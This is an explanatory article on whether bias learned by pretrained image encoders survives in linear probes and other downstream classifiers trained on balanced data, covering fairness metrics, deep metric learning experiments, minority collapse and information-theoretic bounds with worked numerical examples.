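# Whether bias in image embeddings survives in classifiers trained on balanced data

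## Embeddings, downstream classifiers and the meaning of balance

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. It might name the species in a photograph from a wildlife camera, or label a photograph of a retina "diseased" or "healthy". Many classifiers work in two stages. A large neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, the embedding. A much smaller model, the downstream classifier, then predicts the label from those numbers alone. Different organisations often train the two stages on different images, which is why the encoder is also called the upstream model.

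Suppose an encoder learned from images in which some classes or groups of people were scarce, and someone else then uses it to train a classifier on carefully balanced images. Does the balance in the second stage make up for the imbalance in the first? Published experiments have given conflicting results, and some of the confusion arises because "bias", "balance" and "gap" each have several meanings.

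### Why one party trains the encoder and another reuses it

The main reason is cost. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe an encoder from Meta with 6.7 billion adjustable weights. They selected 1.689 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, added some smaller collections, and trained the encoder on 256 graphics processors. Pre-training took 61,440 processor-hours, or about ten days with all 256 running.

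At the other end of the scale, Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, wanted a classifier for British wildlife that could tell the native red squirrel from the invasive grey. DeepFaune, an existing classifier from a French consortium of more than fifty partners, labels both "squirrel". It is built on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Fergus replaced DeepFaune's last layer with a new one for 28 British classes and trained on 42,719 cropped photographs. Training took 48 minutes on one graphics processor. With a tenth of the photographs, it took about 22 minutes, and accuracy on images from an outside archive was similar. Fergus writes that open weights make this possible for groups that "could never train such a backbone [encoder] themselves".

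Someone who reuses an encoder must decide how much of it to change. A frozen encoder keeps all its weights fixed while the downstream classifier trains. Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the encoder change, which takes more computing and, with few images, can erase the general features that made the encoder worth reusing. Fergus took a middle course, training the new layer with the encoder frozen and then also unfreezing the last 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks of layers. Freezing the encoder also lets several tasks share the same embedding, which takes only a single pass to compute.

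### One image, from pixels to label

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compare models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and one arm of their benchmark is the two-stage method in its plainest form. Call the photograph x and the encoder f. The encoder produces the embedding

z = f(x).

For the largest DINOv3 model, z is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number may not mean anything to a person, but a good encoder places similar pictures near one another, so the list's position relative to other lists carries the information. *Injecting fairness into machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) gives an example in which golden finches land in one region of the embedding space and cardinals in another. Fergus used this property to look for near-duplicate photographs, linking any two images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (a value of 1 means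 that the two lists point in exactly the same direction).

The classifier comes next. Restrepo and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

For example, suppose a classifier has weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.6) and b = −0.2, and the image embedding is just three numbers, z = (0.5, −1, 2). The weighted sum plus b is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier labels the image "diseased".

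A linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder's embeddings is called a linear probe. For a yes-or-no task using DINOv3's longest embedding, training fits 4,097 numbers (4,096 weights and the constant) and leaves the encoder's 6.7 billion parameters unchanged. A support vector machine, a random forest or another method can replace logistic regression, but each receives only z, so none can recover a detail that f has discarded.

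### Three things called bias

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a tidy way to separate the meanings of bias in training data. They treat an image as a combination of core features, which really do indicate the label y, and attributes a, which need not: the background, the lighting, the age or sex of the person. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label given an image into three factors:

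P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The factor P(y) is how common the class is. If 900 training images show healthy eyes and 100 show diseased ones, there is a class imbalance, and P(y) pulls doubtful cases towards "healthy". In experiments on images without people, such as birds or cars, class imbalance is usually the only kind of imbalance that researchers introduce. The majority classes are then those with many images in the encoder's training data, and the minority classes are those with few.

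The middle factor concerns attributes, which can cause problems in two ways. First, the training data may include too few images of some group, such as older patients, whatever their diagnosis. Yang and colleagues call this attribute imbalance, though group imbalance is a plainer name when the attribute marks a group of people. Second, an attribute and the label may be correlated in the training data but not in general, which is a spurious association. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes such attributes as partly predictive of the label but causally irrelevant to it.

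Real datasets tend to mix these three kinds of bias. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which 3,498 show a landbird against land and only 56 show a waterbird against land. Yang and colleagues identify all three kinds of bias in it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that researchers often use to predict hair colour, the largest combination of label and group has 71,629 training images and the smallest has 1,387.

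Not every link between a group and a label is spurious. Zewe notes that a clinician who reads mammograms would want to keep some information about sex, because breast cancer is much more common in women. Whether an association is a bias depends on the task, so it can't be determined from dataset counts alone.

### What "balanced" can mean

Each kind of bias has a matching kind of balance, and a data set can have one kind of balance without the others. The table shows three invented training sets of 1,000 retinal photographs each.

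| Training set | Group 1, diseased | Group 1, healthy | Group 2, diseased | Group 2, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by class only | 450 | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| Balanced by class and by group, each taken alone | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Balanced by combination of class and group | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The top row is balanced by class, with 500 diseased and 500 healthy eyes, but nine out of ten diseased eyes belong to group 1. A model that guessed "diseased" for everyone in group 1 and "healthy" for everyone in group 2 would be right 70% of the time without using any signs of disease. The middle row has 500 images per class and 500 per group, but the same rule would be right 80% of the time. The bottom row is the only one where group membership doesn't help predict the label.

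Practitioners rarely get equal counts by collecting more images. Restrepo and colleagues give images of the rarer class more weight when they fit the probe, and Fergus draws images of rare species more often during training. Both methods balance by class without adding new patients or animals or changing the mix of groups within a class.

The encoder's makers may use "balanced" in yet another sense. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues sorted their image pool into clusters of similar-looking images and sampled evenly across the clusters to get "a balanced coverage of all visual concepts". An algorithm found these clusters, so sampling evenly across them does not guarantee equal numbers per age, sex or skin tone.

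### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of unfairness is the subgroup gap: the score on the better-represented group minus the score on the other. The score can be accuracy or anything else, and the "groups" can be groups of people or, in the bird and car experiments, majority and minority classes. Suppose a probe gives these results on 400 test photographs, where "flagged" means that it predicted disease:

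| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes flagged | 90 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy eyes flagged | 10 of 100 | 45 of 150 |

In group 1, the probe correctly classifies 90 diseased and 90 healthy eyes, an accuracy of 0.90. In group 2, it correctly classifies 40 diseased and 105 healthy eyes, an accuracy of 0.725. The subgroup gap in accuracy is 0.175.

Accuracy does not distinguish missed disease from false alarms, so researchers also use definitions based on particular decisions. Y is the true label, Ŷ is the predicted label and G is the group. For both labels, 1 means disease.

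Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2).

The probe flags 100 of 200 people in group 1 and 85 of 200 in group 2, so the demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.425 = 0.075. A perfect probe would have a larger gap of 0.25, because the disease is more common in group 1 and it would flag 100 people there and 50 in group 2. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity partly for this reason, and propose two definitions of fairness that a perfect predictor always satisfies.

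Their equal opportunity compares only the people who truly are positive:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2).

The true positive rate here is 0.90 for group 1 and 0.80 for group 2, a gap of 0.10. In a screening programme, that gap is the extra share of sick people in group 2 who don't get a referral.

Equalized odds asks for the same equality and, on top of it, for equal false positive rates:

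Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.30, a gap of 0.20. To get a single number, Restrepo and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps, 0.20. Averaging them would give 0.15, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) discusses two difficulties that would remain even if everyone agreed on the formulas. First, when a condition is more common in one group than in another, a predictor cannot in general satisfy equalized odds and also have its scores mean the same thing in both groups. Second, gaps in small groups can be noise. In the example, the true positive rate in group 2 is based on only 50 diseased eyes. A rough 95% interval around the equal-opportunity gap of 0.10 runs from about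 −0.03 to 0.23, so these data do not rule out a gap of zero.

### The balanced control and the excess gap

Of the model families Restrepo and colleagues compared, encoders trained on images alone, with a linear probe, were on average the best at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, but they also had the largest equalized-odds gap between younger and older patients. The probes' training data was balanced by class but not by age within each class. If the gap is real, it could come from the encoder, from the mix of ages in the probes' training data, or from older eyes being harder to read. Restrepo and colleagues call their subgroup gaps descriptive and make no causal claim.

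A balanced control helps to pull these apart. The experimenter trains a second encoder by the same recipe, on balanced images and the same number of them, then freezes it, fits the same kind of classifier on the same balanced data, and scores it on the same test images. Any difference between the two results then comes from the balance of the encoder's training data, give or take chance:

excess gap = gap with the unbalanced encoder − gap with the balanced control.

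If the unbalanced encoder leaves a gap of 0.10 and the control leaves 0.07, the excess gap is 0.03, and most of what looked like inherited bias also appears with the control. *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (Dullerud, Roth and colleagues, 2022), a study of encoders trained to place images of the same class close together, reports a similar pattern in one set-up, where the gap in recall was 0.424 with the unbalanced encoder and 0.36 with the control.

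The question is how large a gap remains when the encoder is frozen and the downstream classifier is trained on balanced data, and how much larger that gap is than the one in the balanced control. An answer also has to specify the kind of balance, since a classifier trained on class-balanced data may still have learned from the data described in the top row of the table above.

This control is impractical for the largest encoders. Few organisations could repeat DINOv3's training, and it is not obvious what would count as a balanced version of 17 billion Instagram images. Clean measurements of the excess gap therefore come from smaller encoders, and researchers studying the large ones mostly have to compare released models with each other.

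Those comparisons do show gaps that people who download the models might inherit. On photographs of household objects from 54 countries, *DINOv2* (2023) reported a difference of 31.7% between high-income and low-income homes. Two years later, Siméoni and colleagues still found a drop of 23% for DINOv3.

A person who downloads an encoder can choose the classifier and its training images, but not the images used to train the encoder. Often they can't find out what those images were, since Fergus cites research showing that many supposedly open models come without information on their training data. Yet the encoder matters a good deal. When Fergus kept the training photographs and the recipe the same but switched to a newer DeepFaune model built on DINOv3, the number of roe deer mistaken for fallow deer fell by 69%. That result concerns accuracy rather than fairness, and part of the encoder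 was free to change during training.

Collecting balanced data for the classifier is probably worth the money if the excess gap is close to zero. If the gap is large, balanced data will help little, and the user would do better to look for another encoder or unfreeze this one. Natalie Dullerud told Zewe in an interview that "you simply can't fix" problems in the embedding downstream. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), who worked with fine-tuned models, argue in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that the effect of balancing the groups depends on how far apart they already are in the pretrained model's embedding space.

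## What unbalanced training does to an embedding

Deep metric learning is well suited to studying how imbalance affects an embedding, because it trains the encoder directly on distances, pulling images of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. Developers use it for face recognition and image search, where the system must handle people or products absent from the training data. Dullerud and colleagues used it to build encoders with a known imbalance.

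### Learning from comparisons

Deep metric learning starts from pairs of images, which are positive if both images belong to the same class and negative if they don't. A triplet combines both kinds of pair by matching an anchor image a with a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. The encoder usually scales every embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere and no two are more than 2 apart.

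The triplet loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For one triplet it is

L(a, p, n) = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + γ),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and γ is a margin, which Dullerud and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose the anchor shows a song sparrow, another song sparrow lies 0.5 away and a house sparrow lies 0.6 away. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training changes the encoder's weights to draw the two song sparrows together and move the house sparrow off. Once the house sparrow is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes anything.

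After a little training most triplets are in that state, so the choice of triplets matters a good deal. The program works on one batch of images at a time (128 in these experiments). It usually fills a batch by drawing some classes at random and taking the same small number of images from each, often two, four or eight. It then forms triplets within the batch. Many triplets picked at random are uninformative, but always taking the negative nearest to the anchor tends to make training unstable and cause overfitting.

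Practitioners therefore compromise. Semi-hard mining chooses a negative that is at most slightly farther from the anchor than the positive is. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are nearly all about 1.4 apart, so distance-weighted sampling favors unusual distances to get negatives that range from near to far.

Other losses vary the same idea:

- The contrastive loss works on pairs, adding a penalty for any distance within a positive pair and for any negative pair closer than a margin.
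- The margin loss also uses pairs, but it learns the boundary distance that should separate positive pairs from negative ones.
- The multisimilarity loss weights each pair by its similarity, and compares it with the anchor's other pairs to decide whether to use it.
- Proxy losses, such as Proxy-NCA, learn one stand-in point per class and compare images with those points instead of with each other.

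A rare class suffers because its few images offer little variety. With the recipe above, it still appears in batches as often as any other class, because the program draws classes before it draws images. But a species with 30 training photographs has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 different positive pairs, while a species with three has only three. Training soon satisfies those three pairs against most negatives, after which they contribute little. The photographs show the bird in only three poses, perhaps all in the same light, so the encoder has had little chance to learn which differences between photographs of that species to ignore.

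### How the researchers made biased encoders

Dullerud and colleagues started with two standard image collections, CUB200, which covers 200 bird species, and CARS196, which covers 196 car models. In each, the classes have similar numbers of images, so the researchers could choose where to introduce imbalance. They split each class in half so that every class had both training and test images, whereas metric learning studies often test on classes the encoder has never seen.

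They then picked 50 classes at random, removed 90% of their training images, and gave the remaining classes more images to keep the total constant. For CUB200, that means moving 45 classes' worth of images to 150 classes, an increase of about 30% each, so a majority class has roughly 13 times as many images as a minority class. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results. This matters because some birds are harder to tell apart than others, and a single draw might have put too many of the hard ones in the minority. The balanced control used the original data.

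The encoder was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers replaced its output with a 128-number embedding and trained it for 150 passes through the data. The encoder therefore had general visual features it could use for the minority classes before the unbalanced training began, and the experiment measures what that training does to those features.

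### Three definitions of a fair embedding

The fairness definitions in the previous section need predictions, which an embedding doesn't make. Dullerud and colleagues therefore wrote three definitions based on the positions of images in the embedding. Here f is the encoder, Y(x) is the class of image x, and groups 1 and 2 are the images of the majority and minority classes, except in the experiments on faces, where they are groups of people.

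Their first definition concerns nearest neighbours. Let NN_k(x) be the k images whose embeddings lie closest to that of x. The embedding is fair if an image has the same chance in both groups of finding its own class among them:

Pr(some x′ in NN_k(x) has Y(x′) = Y(x) | x in group 1) = Pr(some x′ in NN_k(x) has Y(x′) = Y(x) | x in group 2).

The condition gets weaker as k grows, since one match among ten neighbours is easier to find than one match in a single neighbour.

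Alignment, the next definition, compares average distances. Let P₁ be the positive pairs with at least one image from group 1, and P₂ the same for group 2. Alignment requires

E[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over P₁] = E[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over P₂],

and the same equality for negative pairs. An embedding fails if, say, photographs of a common bird form a tight cluster while those of a rare bird lie scattered.

The last definition, uniformity, ignores the classes and asks whether the embedding uses its dimensions equally well for both groups:

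U(f(X₁)) = U(f(X₂)),

where X₁ and X₂ are the images of the two groups and U is any measure of how evenly a set of points spreads out.

To apply the definitions, the researchers used three scores. Recall@1 is the share of images whose single nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, which is the first definition with k = 1. Normalized mutual information (NMI) stands in for alignment. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into as many clusters C as there are classes, and the score is

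NMI = 2·I(Y; C) / (H(Y) + H(C)),

where H measures how varied a set of labels is and I how much the clusters reveal about the classes. It equals 1 when the clusters match the classes exactly.

To measure uniformity, they took the singular values of the embeddings, which describe how much the points vary along each independent direction. The score is the mismatch between a perfectly even distribution and the distribution of those values, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of zero means the points vary equally in every direction, and a higher score means a few directions dominate.

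### The gaps in the embedding

With the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, the Recall@1 gap between majority and minority classes on CUB200 was 0.212 ± 0.029 across the ten draws. In the balanced control, the gap was 0.017 in the main results and 0.008 in the supplement. Either figure leaves an excess gap of about 0.2. Every other loss gave similar results, as these figures from the unbalanced encoders on CUB200 show.

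| Loss | Choice of comparisons | Recall@1 gap | NMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | Distance-weighted | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| Triplet | Semi-hard | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| Contrastive | Distance-weighted | 0.168 | 0.109 |
| Margin | Semi-hard | 0.187 | 0.092 |
| Multisimilarity | Built into the loss | 0.187 | 0.113 |
| Margin | Distance-weighted | 0.212 | 0.112 |
| Proxy-NCA | Class stand-ins | 0.256 | 0.142 |

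In the controls, the Recall@1 gaps were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the NMI gaps were within about 0.01 of zero. The paper's text gives 21% as the largest gap in the embedding, but the gap for Proxy-NCA is higher. On the cars, the NMI gap was 0.124 with the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling and 0.148 with Proxy-NCA, while the gaps in all the controls were slightly negative. The gaps on the cars also grew as the researchers made the imbalance more severe.

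The overall score barely changed despite these effects. On the birds, overall Recall@1 with the margin loss fell from 0.786 in the control to 0.780. If each class has about the same number of test images, a gap of 0.212 around that average puts the majority classes near 0.83 and the minority classes near 0.62, whereas both were near 0.78 in the control. By this estimate, roughly a fifth of the excess gap comes from majority classes improving with their extra images, and the rest from minority classes getting worse.

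The uniformity results are harder to interpret. With the margin loss, the majority score minus the minority score was −0.042 in the control and 0.000 with the unbalanced encoder. Dullerud and colleagues count the second as the larger gap because zero is greater than −0.042. But their definition of fairness requires equal scores, and by that standard the unbalanced encoder is fairer. The control's figure is probably negative because 50 classes fill fewer directions than 150 do. If unbalanced training then scatters the photographs of the rare birds, they vary in more directions and the difference shrinks. Uniformity can therefore be equal even when clustering is poor, so Recall@1 and NMI are better guides here.

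The same study includes two face datasets that were already imbalanced. On CelebA, the Recall@1 gap between the three lightest and the three darkest skin tones was 0.122 with the margin loss. It dropped to 0.005 when the researchers left out the darkest tone, which accounts for less than 1% of the images. So nearly all the measured gap comes from that one small group. The researchers also estimated skin tone from patches of pixels, and extreme lighting can distort those estimates.

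On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, people labelled White make up about 86% of the training images but had the lowest NMI of the four racial groups (0.868, against 0.882 to 0.951). Neither collection has a balanced control, so it is unclear how much of these differences comes from the number of training images per group. The bird and car results are much stronger evidence of that effect, but they don't measure differences between groups of people.

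### When rare classes merge

A separate line of theory predicts a more drastic effect than a gap. It starts with class-balanced data. When a classifier trains on such data for a very long time, the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share. With K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), which is about 96 degrees for ten classes. Researchers call this neural collapse, and despite the name, it is good for classification.

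In unbalanced data the pattern breaks down. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied why, using a drastic simplification. They ignored every layer but the last and treated each image's embedding h as a point that training can place wherever it likes. The last layer holds one class vector w_k for each class k, and the network picks the class whose vector has the largest product with h. Training then amounts to this problem:

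minimise the average loss over all N images, subject to mean ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W and mean ‖h‖² ≤ E_H,

where E_W and E_H are fixed limits on the lengths of the vectors. The limits play the part of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers. Every majority class has R times as many images as every minority class.

As R increases, the angles between the rare classes' vectors narrow. Beyond a threshold the vectors coincide, and the network gives all the rare classes equal probability whatever the image shows. This happens because each image counts equally in the average loss. When R is large, the rare classes barely affect that average, and training lowers it more by using the vectors' limited lengths to separate the common classes. Fang and colleagues named this minority collapse. They proved it only in the limit as R goes to infinity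 and found the finite threshold numerically. Hong and Ling derived the threshold's exact value in 2024.

Real networks behaved as predicted, but only when the imbalance was extreme. Trained on seven common and three rare classes, an 18-layer ResNet reached full collapse at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Each rare class then had only two training images in FashionMNIST and one in CIFAR-10.

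Someone who reuses an encoder discards its last layer, which contains the vectors w_k. If only these vectors merged, a new classifier could replace them. The damage would be permanent only if the embeddings themselves merged.

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) proves that rare classes can merge in the embedding itself. The paper analyses contrastive losses, which have no class vectors, so any merging takes place in the embedding. It considers three or more classes, one common and the others equally rare. Once the common class's share of the data passes a threshold, the best solution puts every image of every rare class at a single point, directly opposite the common class. For InfoNCE, a popular loss that compares one positive with many negatives at once, a share of about 93% is enough to guarantee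 this, or about 94% if the negatives always come from other classes.

They also trained a ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional embedding on three CIFAR-10 classes. With 2,700 images of one class and 150 of each of the others, the two rare classes landed on practically the same point, even though the common class's 90% share was below the threshold at which merging is guaranteed. Milder imbalance moved the rare classes closer together without merging them. With 1,500, 750 and 750 images, the angle between them was 93 or 102 degrees, depending on how the researchers drew the negatives, instead of the 120 degrees that balanced data would have given.

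The theory does not fit the bird experiment well enough to explain its gaps. It assumes that the encoder can place any image anywhere in the embedding, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the number of dimensions is at least the number of classes minus one. CUB200 has 200 classes, so the embedding would need at least 199 dimensions, but it has 128. Also, no bird species has even 1% of the training images, and Nguyen and colleagues list thresholds for several common classes as an open problem.

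A footnote in their paper extends the results to the triplet loss, except for the uniqueness of the best solution. But with a small margin, minority collapse cannot be the best solution for this loss. If two species collapse to the same point, d(a, p) and d(a, n) are both zero, so the loss is γ, or 0.2. Giving each species its own point, with all the points more than 0.2 apart, reduces the loss to zero.

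The way the program draws its batches also helps keep classes from merging. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) changed only how the loss is averaged in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*. They computed the mean loss for each class and then averaged those means, so a class with 50 images counted as much as one with 5,000. They proved that the best solution then has the same evenly spaced pattern as with balanced data.

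Their experiments came very close to this ideal on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the largest class was up to 100 times the size of the smallest. With ten classes and a ratio of 100, class-wise averaging kept all the cosines between class centres near the ideal −0.11. Under ordinary averaging, they ranged from about −0.3 between common classes to about 0.1 between rare ones. Metric learning usually picks classes first and then images from them, which has much the same effect as class-wise averaging.

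All these patterns describe training images, and a tidy arrangement of those images does not guarantee good results on new ones. When Fang and colleagues repeated the rare images during training, the angles between rare classes widened again and test accuracy improved. In one FashionMNIST experiment with R = 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 20% to 57%. The best result never came from repeating each rare image 1,000 times, which would have given the classes equal weight but added no new examples of the rare ones.

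The bird encoders probably have the same problem. Their rare species had about as much weight in training as the common ones but only a few photographs each, so new photographs of those species are more likely to have scattered than merged into one point. Recall@1 and NMI cannot distinguish scattering from merging, because they fall in either case. A classifier trained on balanced data could still separate species that are scattered but distinct, but not species that share a single point.

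## What balanced data can and cannot change when the embedding is fixed

Training a linear probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ cᵢ · loss(w·zᵢ + b, yᵢ),

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label and cᵢ is how much that image counts. Balancing works on the cᵢ. Weighting rare images more heavily or drawing them more often raises their cᵢ, discarding surplus common images sets theirs to zero, and collecting new images adds terms to the sum. The zᵢ stay as they were, because the encoder is frozen.

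### The lowest error an embedding permits

If a diseased eye and a healthy eye have the same embedding, every classifier must give them the same label and get one of them wrong. The best it can do at any point z is to pick the label that is more common there. The error that remains is the Bayes error, and each group has its own:

e_g(Z) = E[1 − max_y Pr(Y = y | Z = z, G = g)],

where the average runs over the images of group g. This is a floor on the error in group g for every classifier that receives z, even one that also knows the group.

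An encoder can raise the floor but never lower it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, start from the inequality in their title, I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing an image, in other words, cannot add information about its label. They prove the matching result for the Bayes error with two classes. The reason is that a classifier h that reads z = f(x) is also a classifier of x, namely h(f(x)), so the best classifier of x does at least as well. The same argument works within each group:

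error of any classifier in group g ≥ e_g(Z) ≥ e_g(X).

The difference e_g(Z) − e_g(X) is how much the encoder increased the Bayes error for that group. It can be zero even if the encoder discarded a lot of information. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) points out that many irreversible transformations leave the Bayes error unchanged.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the floor just described. Bias is the extra error of a model too rigid to match the best rule, and variance is the extra error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in these three terms. If the noise differs, closing the gap on average requires either more information about each person or added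 bias or variance, and adding bias or variance usually means doing worse on the better-served group. More examples of a scarce group can reduce its variance, and a different mix of groups can shift bias from one to the other, but neither changes the noise.

### Three small examples

In the examples below, group 1 was common in the encoder's training data and group 2 was rare. Healthy and diseased eyes are equally frequent in both groups, and the embeddings of each kind of eye follow a normal distribution. The arithmetic would be the same for two common and two rare species of bird.

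Balancing the training data cannot restore information that the embedding has lost. In a simple example, the embedding is a single number. Healthy and diseased eyes centre on −2 and +2 in group 1, and on −0.5 and +0.5 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. The best threshold is 0 for each group, so it is also 0 for any mixture of them. The error is 2.3% in group 1 and 30.9% in group 2, whether group 2 supplies 1% or half of the classifier's training images. These are the lowest errors possible with this embedding, so balancing does not change them. If healthy and diseased eyes in group 2 had merged into one point, as in minority collapse, the lowest possible error for that group would be 50%.

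A gap like this can arise even when the encoder is equally noisy for every group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) showed for linear regression that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can leave one group with larger errors, even with unlimited data on both groups.

In this case, the encoder places group 2 one unit higher than group 1. Healthy and diseased eyes are centred at −1 and +1 in group 1 and at 0 and +2 in group 2, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The encoder separates healthy from diseased eyes equally well in both groups, but the right threshold is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2.

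| Threshold | Group 1: healthy flagged | Group 1: diseased missed | Group 1: error | Group 2: healthy flagged | Group 2: diseased missed | Group 2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (best when 90% of training images show group 1) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 42.1% | under 0.1% | 21.0% |
| 0.5 (best on balanced data) | 0.1% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 0 for group 1, 1 for group 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

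Balancing removes an accuracy gap of 18.5 percentage points here, although group 1's error more than triples. The two groups then have equal accuracy but different kinds of error. The balanced classifier misses about one in six diseased eyes in group 1 and almost none in group 2, an equal-opportunity gap of 0.157. Almost all of its false alarms are in group 2.

A separate threshold for each group brings both down to 2.3%, but the classifier then needs group information, which it may be able to get from the embedding. Suppose the embedding also contains a number v that is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. A linear probe that flags an eye when z − v > 0 applies the right threshold to everyone. So group information, which many fairness methods try to remove, can make a fixed embedding fairer to use.

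How often that is possible depends on the images. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the ideal prediction as a mixture of one rule per group:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

If the image makes a person's group obvious, a model can apply that group's own rule. Otherwise, it applies the same blend of the groups' rules to everyone. Classifiers trained to recognise groups in medical images had AUCs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. A probe on retinal embeddings would therefore often have to compromise between the rules for each sex, while a probe on X-ray embeddings would not.

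**Spurious association.** This embedding has two numbers. The first, u, reflects the disease and averages −1 for healthy eyes and +1 for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The second, v, is +1 for camera A and −1 for camera B. In the classifier's training data, 90% of the diseased eyes come from camera A and 90% of the healthy eyes come from camera B.

On those data, the best classifier flags an eye when 2u + 2.2v > 0. It misses 54% of the diseased eyes from camera B but only 1.8% of those from camera A. When the training data have equal numbers of each combination of class and camera, v no longer predicts disease, so its best weight is zero and the error is 15.9% for both cameras. This is a large improvement for diseased eyes from camera B, but if the original association between camera and disease persists in use, overall error rises from 7.0% to 15.9%. This kind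 of balancing is therefore worthwhile only if the association will not hold in use.

Last-layer retraining, which refits only a network's final layer, relies on this effect. It works because the encoder outputs u and v as separate numbers. If it output only their sum, diseased eyes from camera B and healthy eyes from camera A would both centre on 0, and the best classifier on fully balanced data would then misclassify half of each group.

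### A bound on the demographic parity gap

One kind of unfairness has a ceiling that depends on the embedding alone. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of embeddings in the two groups. Their total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of embeddings. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The demographic parity gap of any classifier is at most d_TV. To prove it, let S be the set of embeddings that the classifier flags:

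|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)| = |P₁(S) − P₂(S)|
≤ max over all sets E of |P₁(E) − P₂(E)| = d_TV(P₁, P₂).

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive the bound from a version of the data-processing inequality for distances between distributions. It holds whether the classifier is a linear probe or a random forest, and whether or not the training data are balanced. For example, if the best possible predictor of group membership from the embedding is right 60% of the time, averaged over the two groups, then d_TV is 0.2 and no classifier's parity gap can exceed 0.2.

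The proof does not use the true labels, so the bound cannot limit gaps in accuracy. Suppose the healthy eyes of group 1 cluster around −2 and its diseased eyes around +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder spreads the eyes of group 2 over the same two clusters regardless of disease. The groups' distributions are identical, so d_TV is zero and every classifier flags the same share of each group. But a threshold of 0 misclassifies 2.3% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) warn in *Fair Representation* that predictions from an embedding with no group information can still be as unfair as possible when measured by equal opportunity or equalized odds.

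Zhao and Gordon's bound on the accuracy gap includes two more terms, the sum of the noise in the two groups and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. In their experiment, they trained a network to predict income from US census records while a second network, an adversary, tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer. With the heaviest penalty for letting the adversary succeed, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028, but the gap in error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112, and the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

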